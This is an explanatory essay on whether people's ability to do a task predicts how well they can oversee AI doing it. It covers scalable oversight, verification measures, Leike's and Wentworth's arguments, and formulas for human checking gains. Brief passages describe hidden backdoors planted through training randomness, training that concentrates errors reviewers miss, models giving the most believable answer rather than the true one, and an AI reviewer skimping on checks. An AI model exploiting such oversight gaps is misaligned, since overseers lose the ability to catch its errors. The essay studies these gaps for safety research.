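# Whether people's ability to do a task predicts how well they can oversee AI doing it

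## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people watch and judge what an AI system produces, and step in when it goes wrong. European law requires it for many uses of AI, and AI companies rely on it when they train their models. It works only if the overseers can tell right outputs from wrong ones. It seems natural to assume that this is easier when they could have done the work themselves, and harder when the AI finds something in the data that no person can find.

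Two medical systems illustrate the contrast. One reads mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. It outlines a suspicious area and scores how suspicious it looks. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, shows an example from a 71-year-old woman with an invasive cancer. The other reads photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained it on photographs from about 85,000 people to predict whether a patient is male or female.

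Suppose each system delivers one output and a doctor has to say what might be wrong with it. The radiologist can suggest that the outlined mass may be a harmless cyst, that two layers of normal tissue may overlap there, or that the same spot may have looked the same two years ago. The ophthalmologist who receives the word "female" has no ground for agreeing or disagreeing, however long they study the photograph. Korot and colleagues write that retina specialists "cannot readily perform this task". In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of retinas, one male and one female, and the ophthalmologists picked out the male one 51.6% of the time, which is close to chance. An ophthalmologist could still object that the photograph is blurred, but that would be a reason for caution about the output,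 not a reason to think that "male" is the better answer.

A *substitution task* is one that trained people can already do to a useful standard and that someone hands to an AI system, such as reading mammograms. *Superhuman pattern-finding* is reaching a conclusion that no expert can reach from the same data, such as identifying a person's sex from an image of their retina. The claim is that people can oversee AI better on substitution tasks than on superhuman pattern-finding.

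Versions of this claim appear in the literature. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, holds that where a task offers no limited, self-contained test of an answer, verification "collapses back into full competence". By contrast, Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, argues in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that evaluating work is easier than producing it. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns only tasks without such a test. How much they conflict depends largely on how many tasks are like that.

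The claim could also be a comparison of tasks or of people. It may mean that people check AI better on tasks they can do themselves, which matters to a regulator deciding which systems may run under human review. Or it may mean that people who are better at a task are also better at checking AI on it, which matters to a hospital deciding which of its radiologists should do the reviewing. Evidence for one reading does not automatically support the other.

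### Terms and measures

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The claim concerns evaluation, so *oversight* here has a narrower meaning: telling right outputs from wrong ones well enough to accept, correct or stop them. An operator who can stop a system but can't tell when to do so does not have oversight in this sense.

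People can evaluate at two levels. A *case check* judges one output, as the radiologist does with one outlined mass. A *system audit* estimates the error rate over many outputs. The ophthalmologist cannot do a case check from the photograph, but anyone with access to patient records can do an audit, even without any knowledge of eyes. Korot and colleagues ran their model on 1,287 photographs of people whose sex they had on file and found 86.5% of the answers correct. Knowing that roughly one output in seven is wrong may be enough to decide whether to buy the system. It helps much less with an individual patient, because the audit doesn't identify which outputs are wrong.

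*Doing ability* is how often a person or model gets a task right unaided. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured it for language models by having each model attempt each problem 64 times and taking the share of correct answers. A model that answers correctly 48 times has a doing ability of 75% on that problem. People seldom repeat a task 64 times, so researchers usually measure their doing ability as the share of many different cases they get right. A radiologist who classifies 90 of 100 mammograms correctly has a doing ability of 90% on that set.

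*Checking ability* is how well a person or model separates correct outputs from wrong ones, and it takes two numbers to describe. The *acceptance rate* is the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts, and the *error detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the checker rejects. (Most papers on verification, including Zhou and colleagues', call these the true positive rate and the true negative rate.) Suppose an AI system produces 900 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones. If a checker accepts 855 of the correct ones and rejects 30 of the wrong ones, the acceptance rate is 95% and the error detection rate is 30%.

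Neither rate is enough on its own, and neither is the overall share of correct verdicts. The checker reached the correct verdict on 885 outputs, while a colleague who accepted all 1,000 without looking would have been correct on 900 but caught no errors. The average of the two rates, which researchers call balanced accuracy, correctly ranks the first checker higher, at 62.5% compared with 50%. But a checker who rejects everything also scores 50%, so balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish between accepting everything and rejecting everything.

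Medical papers report two other rates that are easy to confuse with these. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with a condition whom a reader or a test identifies, and *specificity* is the share of patients without it whom the reader or test clears. Both describe how well somebody reads images, so they measure doing ability. Suppose an AI system reads images from 100 women, 10 of whom have cancer, and flags 8 of those 10 and 4 of the 90 healthy women. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 86 out of 90, or about 96%. It has made six errors: two missed cancers and four false alarms. A radiologist who looks only at the flagged images and dismisses three of the false alarms has an error detection rate of 50%, having caught three of the six errors but neither of the missed cancers.

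When a system produces a score instead of a yes or no, researchers often report the *AUC*, or "area under the curve". This is the chance that the system scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a system gives scores of 9, 7 and 4 to three mammograms with cancer, and 6 and 2 to two without. There are six ways to pair a cancer image with a healthy one, and the cancer image has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 4 against 6), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The ophthalmologists who chose between a male and a female retina took essentially the same test, so their 51.6% is on the same scale as the AUC of 0.93 that Korot and colleagues report for their model, although the photographs were different. Because the AUC describes ranking over all possible cut-offs, it does not measure how many mistakes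 the system makes at the cut-off a hospital uses, or how well anyone can catch them.

All these figures depend on the *reference standard*, which is whatever a study counts as the right answer, such as a biopsy result or the verdict of a panel of experts. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of mammograms, shows how much the choice of standard can change a figure. The newer version of the model gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. If screening had found 150 of 200 cancers and the other 50 were interval cancers, a study that counted only those found at screening would report 93.5%, while one that counted all 200 would report about 81% for the same model and images. In the retina model's test set, one person's recorded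 sex differed from their genetic sex. The model's answer matched the genetic sex, but the study scored it as an error because its reference standard was the record.

### Four combinations of doing and checking

People's ability to do a task and their ability to check it both vary by degree, so the table below sets a cut-off for each, which gives four combinations. People "can do" a task if trained people get it right often enough to be useful. They "can check" it if they can judge a single output with the material and time available before the decision is due.

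| | People can check the result | People cannot check the result |
|---|---|---|
| **People can do the task** | Marking a suspicious mass on a mammogram: a radiologist looks at the outlined area | Writing software and running experiments, when an AI agent does it faster than engineers can read the results |
| **People cannot do the task** | Finding the prime factors of a very large number: anyone with a computer can multiply them | Telling a patient's sex from a retinal photograph that comes without a record |

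The claim predicts that nearly all tasks fall into the top left and bottom right cells. If a list had 50 tasks that people can do and 50 that they cannot, people might be able to check 45 of the first group and only 5 of the second. If being able to do a task did not predict being able to check it, people could check about the same number in each group.

The factoring example shows that the bottom-left cell is not quite empty. Most people need a while to find the two primes whose product is 8,051, but only a few seconds to confirm that 83 times 97 is 8,051, and the gap widens enormously as the numbers grow. Checking a task therefore does not always require the ability to do it. The claim could still be true of most tasks, and we need evidence to tell whether that cell contains much besides mathematical curiosities.

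The top right cell gets less attention, but I would not assume it is small. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives two separate conditions that strain human supervision: the agent acts faster than a person can review its work, or it operates outside the reviewer's expertise. Only the second depends on whether the reviewer could have done the task. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no literature on how human reviewers could keep up when AI systems do research and produce code and experiments in bulk. An engineer who could have written any page of that code may wrongly believe they are able to oversee it.

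A task can also move to another cell without anyone getting better at it. If the ophthalmologist has the patient's record, the retina example moves from the bottom right to the bottom left. This is an *outcome check*, which means comparing a prediction with an independent record or with what later happened. A *certificate*, which is something that comes with an answer and makes it quick to test, can have the same effect. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) uses the example of an AI system that says whether a maze has a way through. If the system only answers yes or no, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer. If it also draws the path, the person can check the answer by following the path. The path is a certificate, and so are the factors of a number.

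For other tasks, verifying an answer seems to take essentially the same knowledge as solving the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which had language models check one another's answers, identifies a group of such tasks and connects the result with an earlier finding that models can improve their own work on Sudoku but not on recalling facts. A checker can spot a wrong Sudoku grid by finding a repeated digit in a row, column or box, but a wrong date has no such visible error.

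### What depends on the answer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards answers that they rate highly. If the raters accept a certain kind of error, the training rewards that error along with the correct answers. Leike said in 2024 that the people companies hired could usually still tell a good chatbot response from a bad one, but expected them to become weak supervisors as models overtook them. The field that works on this problem is called *scalable oversight*. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The paper proposes experiments on tasks that specialists can do and unaided non-specialists cannot, so that the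 specialists can supply the reference standard. Leike points out that this stops working once there are no better specialists to hire.

The law also relies on the person checking the AI. The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a central requirement for high-risk systems, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary of a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). The checklist asks, among other things, whether an organisation's users are trained and competent. EU platform law calls for "appropriately qualified staff" to review complaints about content moderation, but according to Verfassungsblog (2025) it is unclear whether their review is enough to correct the errors. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), writes that procedures combining a person with a decision-support system can work only if the person can fully assess the output. The EDPS calls it a flawed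 assumption that operators will inevitably catch anomalies, and adds that people who face highly specialised data may feel too unqualified to object.

The meaning of "competent" in such rules should depend on whether the claim is true. If checking a task requires being able to do it, a competent overseer is someone who could have done the job, and no one is competent to check the individual outputs of a system like the retina model. If not, requiring domain experts may select for the wrong skill, and the money might be better spent on records to compare outputs against.

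The question has become more pressing because AI now exceeds people on many tasks. In mathematics, the standard tests for language models went from grade-school arithmetic to research-level problems that take experts days in about five years, according to Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. They conclude that people can no longer reliably both write questions hard enough to challenge the best models and verify the answers. Yet in the test they propose, people still settle disputes when AI judges cannot agree. These people rule on narrow points, such as whether a counterexample refutes one step of a proof. The design makes sense only if someone who could not have written the proof can still judge the counterexample.

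## Three ways to check an answer, and what each asks of the checker

Suppose a route planner shows a journey time of under three hours from a driver's home to a hospital. She can check it by planning the journey herself with a map. She can also ask for the planner's route, trace it on the map and add up the driving times. Or she can drive there and time the journey.

A person can check an AI system's answer by redoing the task and comparing results, by testing a certificate or argument that comes with the answer, or by waiting for the outcome. Only redoing the task requires the checker to be fully able to do it.

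| Way of checking | Skill | Time | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redo the task and compare | Enough to do the task about as well as the system | About as long as the work itself | Everything the system had to work from |
| Test a certificate or argument | Enough to recognise a correct solution | Often a small fraction of the work | Something delivered with the answer that shows whether it is right |
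| Wait for the outcome | Enough to read the result | Until the result arrives | A record that someone can match to the answer |

### Redoing the task

A checker who redoes the task is only as reliable as their own answers. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A person who gets 80% right answers the same questions and rejects every answer that differs from their own. If the two make their mistakes independently, the person rejects 80 of the 100 wrong answers, but also 180 of the 900 correct ones, so 69% of the rejections are the person's own mistakes. If the person's answer replaced the system's each time, accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%. When the two disagree, the checker should therefore look again rather than assume the system is wrong.

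In practice, the mistakes may not be independent. If the same blurred images mislead both the system and the person, the person might be right on only 50 of the system's 100 errors, which would lower the error detection rate to 50%. Agreement is better evidence when a question has many possible answers, because two wrong answers will rarely match by chance.

Comparing answers also works only if there is one right answer. If a manager writes her own version of an AI-written strategy memo, the differences between the two don't show that either is wrong.

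### Testing a certificate or an argument

The driver who traces the planner's route has to read a map and add, but she doesn't have to be good at finding routes. Psychologists have studied the same situation in groups. Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos list four conditions under which one member can demonstrate an answer to the rest. The group must share a language or a mathematical system, and must have enough information to solve the problem within that system. The members who can't solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member who has solved it must have the ability, motivation and time to show the others. When a puzzle meets these conditions, only one member has to find the right answer. *In Search of Verifiability* applies this work to AI advice.

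The last condition concerns the solver, and an AI system that outputs only the word "female" for a retinal photograph does not meet it.

Many certificates can prove that something exists but not that it doesn't. If the route planner displays "no route under three hours", there is no route to trace, so the driver has to search the map herself or trust the answer. A small change to the question can also make a certificate useless. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, gives the example of a maze with three exits, where the system has to name the exit with the shortest path from the start. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the path to that one exit would hardly help a person check the answer, but that drawing the shortest paths to all three would. Even then, the person has to trust that no shorter paths exist, since a drawn path proves only that an exit is at most that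 far away.

An argument is a looser kind of certificate, because the checker has to judge each step. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives the example of a language model that points to a buggy line of code and an input that makes it fail. A programmer can confirm that bug much more easily than she could have found it, but the code may contain others that the model didn't point out.

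Someone who can recognise a wrong answer may still be unable to supply the right one. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort images into 1,000 categories, the first with 80% accuracy and the second with 50%. The AI system helping them is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both people see exactly when it is right. If they accept its correct answers and solve the other cases themselves, the first reaches 82% accuracy (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and the second 55% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). Both check the AI's answers perfectly, but the person who is better at sorting images corrects more of its errors.

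### Waiting for the outcome

Waiting for the outcome takes the least skill. As Leike points out, you don't have to understand a chess player's strategy to see who won. But the outcome has to arrive in time to be useful, and someone has to be able to trace it back to the answer.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a case where tracing fails. A company has 100 workers, and its product works only if every one of them does their part correctly. When the product fails, the worker who built one connector still doesn't know whether he did his job properly, and finding out would be a large project in itself. A commenter on the essay adds cases where the outcome came late, including zeppelins, supersonic passenger aircraft and hydrogenated vegetable oil. People discovered what was wrong with these only after building and selling them,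 sometimes decades later.

Chance can also make a good answer look bad. Fok and Weld describe an AI system that makes the same recommendation for two identical loan applications. One borrower repays and the other defaults. A lender learns little from either case alone. But if the system gives 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default and 200 of them default, the lender knows that something is wrong. The outcomes of such predictions are therefore much more useful for auditing the system than for checking a single case.

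Waiting to see an answer's effects is sometimes too dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) points out that people can often judge a vague task by its later effects. For example, nobody can say exactly what makes a good document on company culture, but a company can see what happens to its profits. The post argues that this fails for the safety of a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, because nobody can deploy a misaligned one, observe the catastrophe and then correct it. On a smaller scale, a programmer who suspects that AI-written code will attack her computer can't safely run it to find out.

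### The argument that checking is easier than doing

Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. Suppose a school has to fit 50 exams into three time slots so that no pupil has two exams at once. There are 3<sup>50</sup> (more than 10<sup>23</sup>) ways to assign the exams. The best known methods avoid trying them all, but can still become impractically slow as the number of exams grows. To check a finished timetable, you only have to go through the pupils one at a time.

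*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, for which checking a solution is easier than finding one.

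In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it well beyond formal problems. Spectators who could never play professionally can tell who is winning a football match. Buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers judge work in much less time than it took to do. For peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, he estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes 12, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet separate committees reviewing the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

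That figure is less impressive when compared with chance. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would both accept 6.25% and both reject 56.25%, and so agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree on a wrong decision because both missed the same flaw. Leike limits his conclusion to writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

He wants to apply the principle to alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. If this research is easier to evaluate than to produce, people can let AI produce it and concentrate on evaluating it. He adds that if evaluation weren't easier, human researchers would struggle too, because a person who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anyone else that the solution worked.

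This last argument shows that a lot depends on the principle, but not that it is true. Researchers can also convince one another of false claims. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through this substance, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

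Leike gives exceptions to his claim that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a given string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure what is in them without expensive laboratory equipment, and he notes that low-quality products often flood such markets.

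### What the counterexamples show

Wentworth objects to using NP as evidence. A problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so all we learn is that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". He also gives an example where verification is harder than generation. A program *halts* if it eventually finishes instead of running for ever. Writing one that halts is trivial, since it can just print "hello" and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

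The objection about NP is correct, and it removes the formal support for a general principle. The halting example is relevant to AI systems that make things, such as code or essays, but not to those that answer a fixed question about a given case, such as whether a mammogram shows cancer. In the halting example, the writer and the checker face different tasks, because the writer picks one program that she understands while the checker has to deal with whatever program arrives. Signatures work the same way. When both face the same question, checking an answer can never be harder than finding it, because the checker can ignore the answer and work it out from scratch. A radiologist who can read mammograms can always read the one in question herself.

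Even with code, a checker can protect herself if she can choose what to accept. If she needs a program that halts, she can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. She will reject some good programs this way, but she will accept few bad ones. The danger is a program that seems to obviously halt but doesn't. Leike gives a comparable example from alignment research. Someone can plant a hidden weakness in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used during its training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will approve the training code.

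AI systems may produce such outputs without anyone intending it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates a system's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a system makes 50 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time, so they catch 50% overall. If training then removes every error they caught, 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain. The system is now more accurate, but the same reviewers, with the same skill, can expect to catch only about 9 of those 50 errors, or 18%.

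Wentworth's other well-known example, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, is buying a refrigerator. He argues that even with unlimited computing power, he could not write down a test that a refrigerator passes only if it is the best one for him according to his own long-term values, because he doesn't understand those values well enough. One commenter replies that this has nothing to do with NP and that the timetable problem is hard because it needs a lot of computation, whereas choosing a refrigerator is not a formal problem.

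The commenter is right about NP, but Wentworth's practical point still holds. A buyer can easily test whether a refrigerator keeps milk cold, but Wentworth says the properties people can easily test usually leave out some that matter to them. He has often sat at a desk without noticing that the screen put his neck at an awkward angle, and wondered later why his neck hurt.

Another commenter objects that Wentworth is arguing against the wrong claim. A hidden flaw in a refrigerator shows that checking is not easy, but it would show that checking is not easier than doing only if building a better refrigerator took less effort than noticing the flaw. This is a fair defence of Leike's principle, but it also shows that the principle is of little use to an overseer. The principle would hold if checking took a hundredth of the effort of doing the task, but oversight would still fail if that checking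 missed 70% of the errors.

Being able to do a task doesn't supply the missing test either. An engineer who builds refrigerators can't write down the buyer's values any better than the buyer can. She does know which parts tend to fail, and so where to look, but a repairer who has never built a refrigerator may know that too. People who can do a task often also know how it goes wrong, so a study that measures only their ability to do it may attribute the effects of that knowledge to the ability.

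### Alignment research as a test case

Some alignment research can be scored. Researchers at Anthropic had AI agents devise training methods to reduce failures such as deception, and measured the results on safety benchmarks. The best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Scores like these let people compare methods they didn't come up with.

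Somebody still has to decide whether the benchmarks measure what matters. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call this a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgement about it is systematically flawed. The lack of criteria alone would not be a problem. People can reliably tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, even though few could define exactly what a bus looks like.

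Their other main example is combining evidence. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a one in five chance of being wrong. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all rest on the same doubtful assumption, that chance may be as high as one in five. A reviewer could check every paper, find no mistakes, and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

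Leike now relies on a narrower argument. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that his team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He still expects people to be able to follow the work of an AI researcher at about human level, because alignment is "our domain of expertise". This argument assumes that overseers can follow the work because they could have done it themselves, so it doesn't cover systems that are better than their overseers. Leike calls that problem unsolved.

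### Facts that no available test reaches

Some facts may be impossible to check in any of these three ways. Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, imagines a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. People can compare its predictions with what she says. The model may also represent her thoughts in detail, because that would help it predict her words, but nobody can directly check a claim about what she is thinking.

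Christiano calls information *accessible* if people can check it themselves, or if a model trained on things they can check gives it correctly as a by-product. Everything else is *inaccessible*. He contrasts accessible information, such as whether a machine will break tomorrow or whether an argument is convincing, with inaccessible information, such as whether one of the machine's parts has damage that is hard to observe or whether the argument is correct.

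More training does not obviously help. If developers train the model to answer the question "Is Alice happy?", they might get a model that answers from its representation of her thoughts, or one that gives whatever answer they will find most believable. If both pass every check the developers can think of, the checks give no reason to trust one over the other.

Information is often accessible even when only an AI can find the pattern that reveals it. No ophthalmologist can read a patient's sex from the retina, but someone can look it up. People can check a prediction that the patient will have a stroke within ten years by waiting ten years. But no record will ever show whether a drug that this patient didn't take would have prevented the stroke, although a randomised trial can estimate the drug's average effect on a group.

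Accessible information can also confirm an answer without showing why it is right. In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Flint imagines a world with machine learning but without Newton's mechanics, where people train a model to predict the planets' positions in the sky. They could check each prediction with a telescope, but even a long run of correct predictions would not teach them about gravity. Similarly, a patient's record can confirm the answer "female" without showing which feature of the photograph produced it.

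Christiano's standard is also easier to meet than a case check, because he counts a fact as accessible if people can test it even once while training the model. A hospital might train and audit a stroke model on thousands of former patients whose histories it knows, yet have no way to check the model's prediction for a current patient.

### When an explanation helps the checker

Many AI systems give an explanation with their answer, such as a list of the factors that influenced it most. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation helps someone make a particular decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that it matters much less whether the explanation truthfully describes how the system reached the answer. For example, a path through a maze lets a person check the system's answer even if the system found the path only after deciding on that answer. A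 complete list of a model's numerical weights would be truthful, but a doctor or judge couldn't use it to check an answer.

A highlighted passage can be enough to check an answer on one task but not on another. Suppose a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that says so. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. Now suppose a system classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review ends by calling the film terrible, but the reader can find that out only by reading the rest.

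An answer can be right even when its explanation is bad. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to be suspicious. But the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to read the scan from scratch.

Fok and Weld support the thesis with 29 results from earlier studies. They looked for cases where a person and an AI system together did better than either did alone. This happened in all five results where the explanation let people verify the system's answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence score.

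This pattern rests on only five results, and Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification. In two of the five, people could also question the system interactively, which may have helped in other ways. The comparison also measures the accuracy of the final decisions, which depends both on how well people solve the task themselves and on how many of the system's errors they catch.

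Under this thesis, people's ability to do a task also doesn't reliably predict whether an explanation will help them check the answer. Anyone who can read can classify a film review, but the highlights don't help them because they still have to read the whole review. People can also solve mazes, and there the explanation does help, because it saves them most of the work. Explanations of predictions that a defendant will reoffend don't help, because the answer depends on events that haven't happened yet.

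Fok and Weld point out that the checker does need to know what a correct answer looks like. An outline on a mammogram helps a radiologist because she can look inside it and judge whether the mass is suspicious. If the retina model outlined part of a photograph, the ophthalmologist would know where to look, but not which features there show whether the patient is male or female.

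## Measuring what a human check adds, and comparing it across tasks

A radiologist who can look inside an outlined area can check the AI's answer, but her check can still make the final answers worse. She will correct some of the AI's errors and overturn some of its correct answers. Which she does more often depends on how well she checks and how often the AI is wrong.

### The gain on a yes-or-no task

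When an AI system answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether two photographs show the same person, a human checker can accept or reject the answer. Rejecting it means choosing the other answer, so the checker corrects every wrong answer she rejects and introduces an error whenever she rejects a right one.

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *t* the checker's acceptance rate and *d* her error detection rate. A share 1 − *a* of the answers is wrong, and she corrects a share *d* of those. A share *a* is right, and she overturns a share 1 − *t* of those. Compared with the AI working alone, accuracy changes by

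gain = (1 − a) × d − a × (1 − t)

The table applies this to 10,000 answers and a checker who accepts 95% of right answers and catches 60% of wrong ones.

| | AI accuracy 90% | AI accuracy 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the AI | 1,000 | 300 |
| Wrong answers the checker corrects | 600 | 180 |
| Right answers the checker overturns | 450 | 485 |
| Final accuracy | 91.5% | 93.95% |

Her checking raises the weaker system's score by 1.5 points and lowers the stronger system's by about 3. She checks equally well in both cases, but the stronger system gives her fewer errors to correct and more right answers that she could wrongly change.

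She breaks even when the two terms are equal, which means *d*/(1 − *t*) = *a*/(1 − *a*). The left side is how many times more likely she is to reject a wrong answer than a right one, here 0.60/0.05 = 12. The right side is the number of right answers the AI gives for each wrong one, which is 9 at 90% accuracy and about 32 at 97%. This checker therefore helps any system that is less than 92.3% accurate (12 right answers in 13). With a better system, most of her rejections are mistakes. For the 97% system, even catching all 300 errors would not make up for the 485 right answers she spoils. To help that system while still catching 60% of its errors, she would have to reject fewer than 1.9% of its right answers.

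The formula counts all mistakes as equally bad, but a hospital may not. With the 97% system, the checker changes about 2.7 right answers to wrong ones for each error she corrects. Her check could still be worthwhile if the errors she corrects are missed cancers and her own mistakes only lead to unnecessary scans.

### How doing ability comes back in

When a task has many possible answers, rejecting a wrong one doesn't supply the right one, so somebody has to repair it. If that person corrects a share *r* of the wrong answers the checker rejects, and spoils a share *w* of the right answers the checker rejects, the gain becomes (1 − a) × d × r − a × (1 − t) × w. On a yes-or-no task, *r* and *w* are both 1.

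The difference can be large, as Tanveer (2026) showed in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*. A language model attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and solved 52. Three reviewers each judged all 100 solutions: the model itself, a model from another company, and a much weaker model that could solve almost none of the problems. The original model revised each solution a reviewer rejected.

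| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Repaired | Spoiled | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | +6 |
| Another company's model | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | +12 |
| Weak model | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If these had been yes-or-no questions, the same rejections would have added 23 points for the first reviewer and 26 for the second. The first reviewer caught far more errors, but the model corrected only 9 of the 41 caught. The first reviewer's 18 wrong rejections did little damage, mainly because the model repeated its original answer in 15 of those cases. With only 100 problems, the gain of 6 points could be due to chance, and so could the difference between 6 and 12.

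The person who checks an AI's work often also corrects it, so her ability to do the task affects the final accuracy even if it doesn't help her spot errors. Fok and Weld's two image sorters are an example.

A person who ignores the AI's answer and does the task herself helps only if she is more accurate than the AI on the cases she takes over. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) states this condition as a break-even rule. She can help even if she is less accurate than the AI overall. For example, a system that is 95% accurate overall might get only 70% right among the cases it is least sure of, and a person who gets 80% of those right would improve the result by taking them over.

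### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Researchers could test whether people check AI better on tasks they can do by having them check AI outputs on one task they can do and one they can't. But the results could differ for many reasons other than ability.

The AI should be equally accurate on both tasks, because its accuracy enters the formula and because people may check differently when they expect fewer errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a person who keeps looking for an error until further searching isn't worth her time. In his example, finding an error, if there is one, takes five minutes on average. The error takes 10 minutes to fix if she finds it and 600 minutes if she doesn't. She would spend about 12 minutes checking each output of a system that is wrong 10% of the time, and catch about 92% of its errors. With the same skill, she would spend about 6 minutes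 and catch about 72% if the system were wrong only 3% of the time.

Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, which compared figures in short briefs with company filings. When he told it that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. People may react less sharply than this one model did. But they may also miss rare errors even when they aren't trying to save time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets.

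The errors should also be similar across tasks. Reviewers catch obvious errors more often than subtle ones, so a researcher who plants typing mistakes in one task and uses a system's natural errors in another would mostly be measuring the difference between the two kinds of error rather than between the tasks. The mix of false alarms and misses matters for the same reason.

Checkers should have the same time for both tasks. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), people looked at pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The less time they had, the worse they did on the pairs the AI got wrong.

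The two tasks' reference standards should be equally independent of the checkers. If the correct answers come from biopsies on one task and from a panel of doctors on the other, the panel may share the checkers' mistakes and score them as correct.

Some participants should also do each task without seeing the AI's answers. Their results show whether people can do the task at all, and whether the AI's answers help or mislead the others.

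The checkers also have to see enough errors. A system with 95% accuracy makes only two errors in 40 cases, so a checker's error detection rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Researchers can add more errors, but then the system is less accurate than the one they wanted to study, and the checkers may notice.

Finally, researchers have to compare acceptance and error detection together. A checker who becomes more suspicious will catch more errors but also reject more right answers, without getting better at telling the two apart. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, separates ability from caution. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to monitoring AI systems. The theory's usual measure of ability, *discriminability*, converts each of the two rates into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve and adds them. It is 0 for someone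 who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. A checker with an acceptance rate of 95% and an error detection rate of 60% has a discriminability of about 1.9, and so does one with rates of 80% and 85%. The two are about equally able, but with a 90% accurate system the first adds 1.5 points and the second, who is more suspicious, subtracts 9.5.

To test whether people who are better at a task are also better at checking AI's work on it, researchers can give everyone the same task and the same set of AI outputs. They measure each person's ability on some cases and their checking on others, and see whether the two are correlated.

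### What 106 experiments found about human–AI teams

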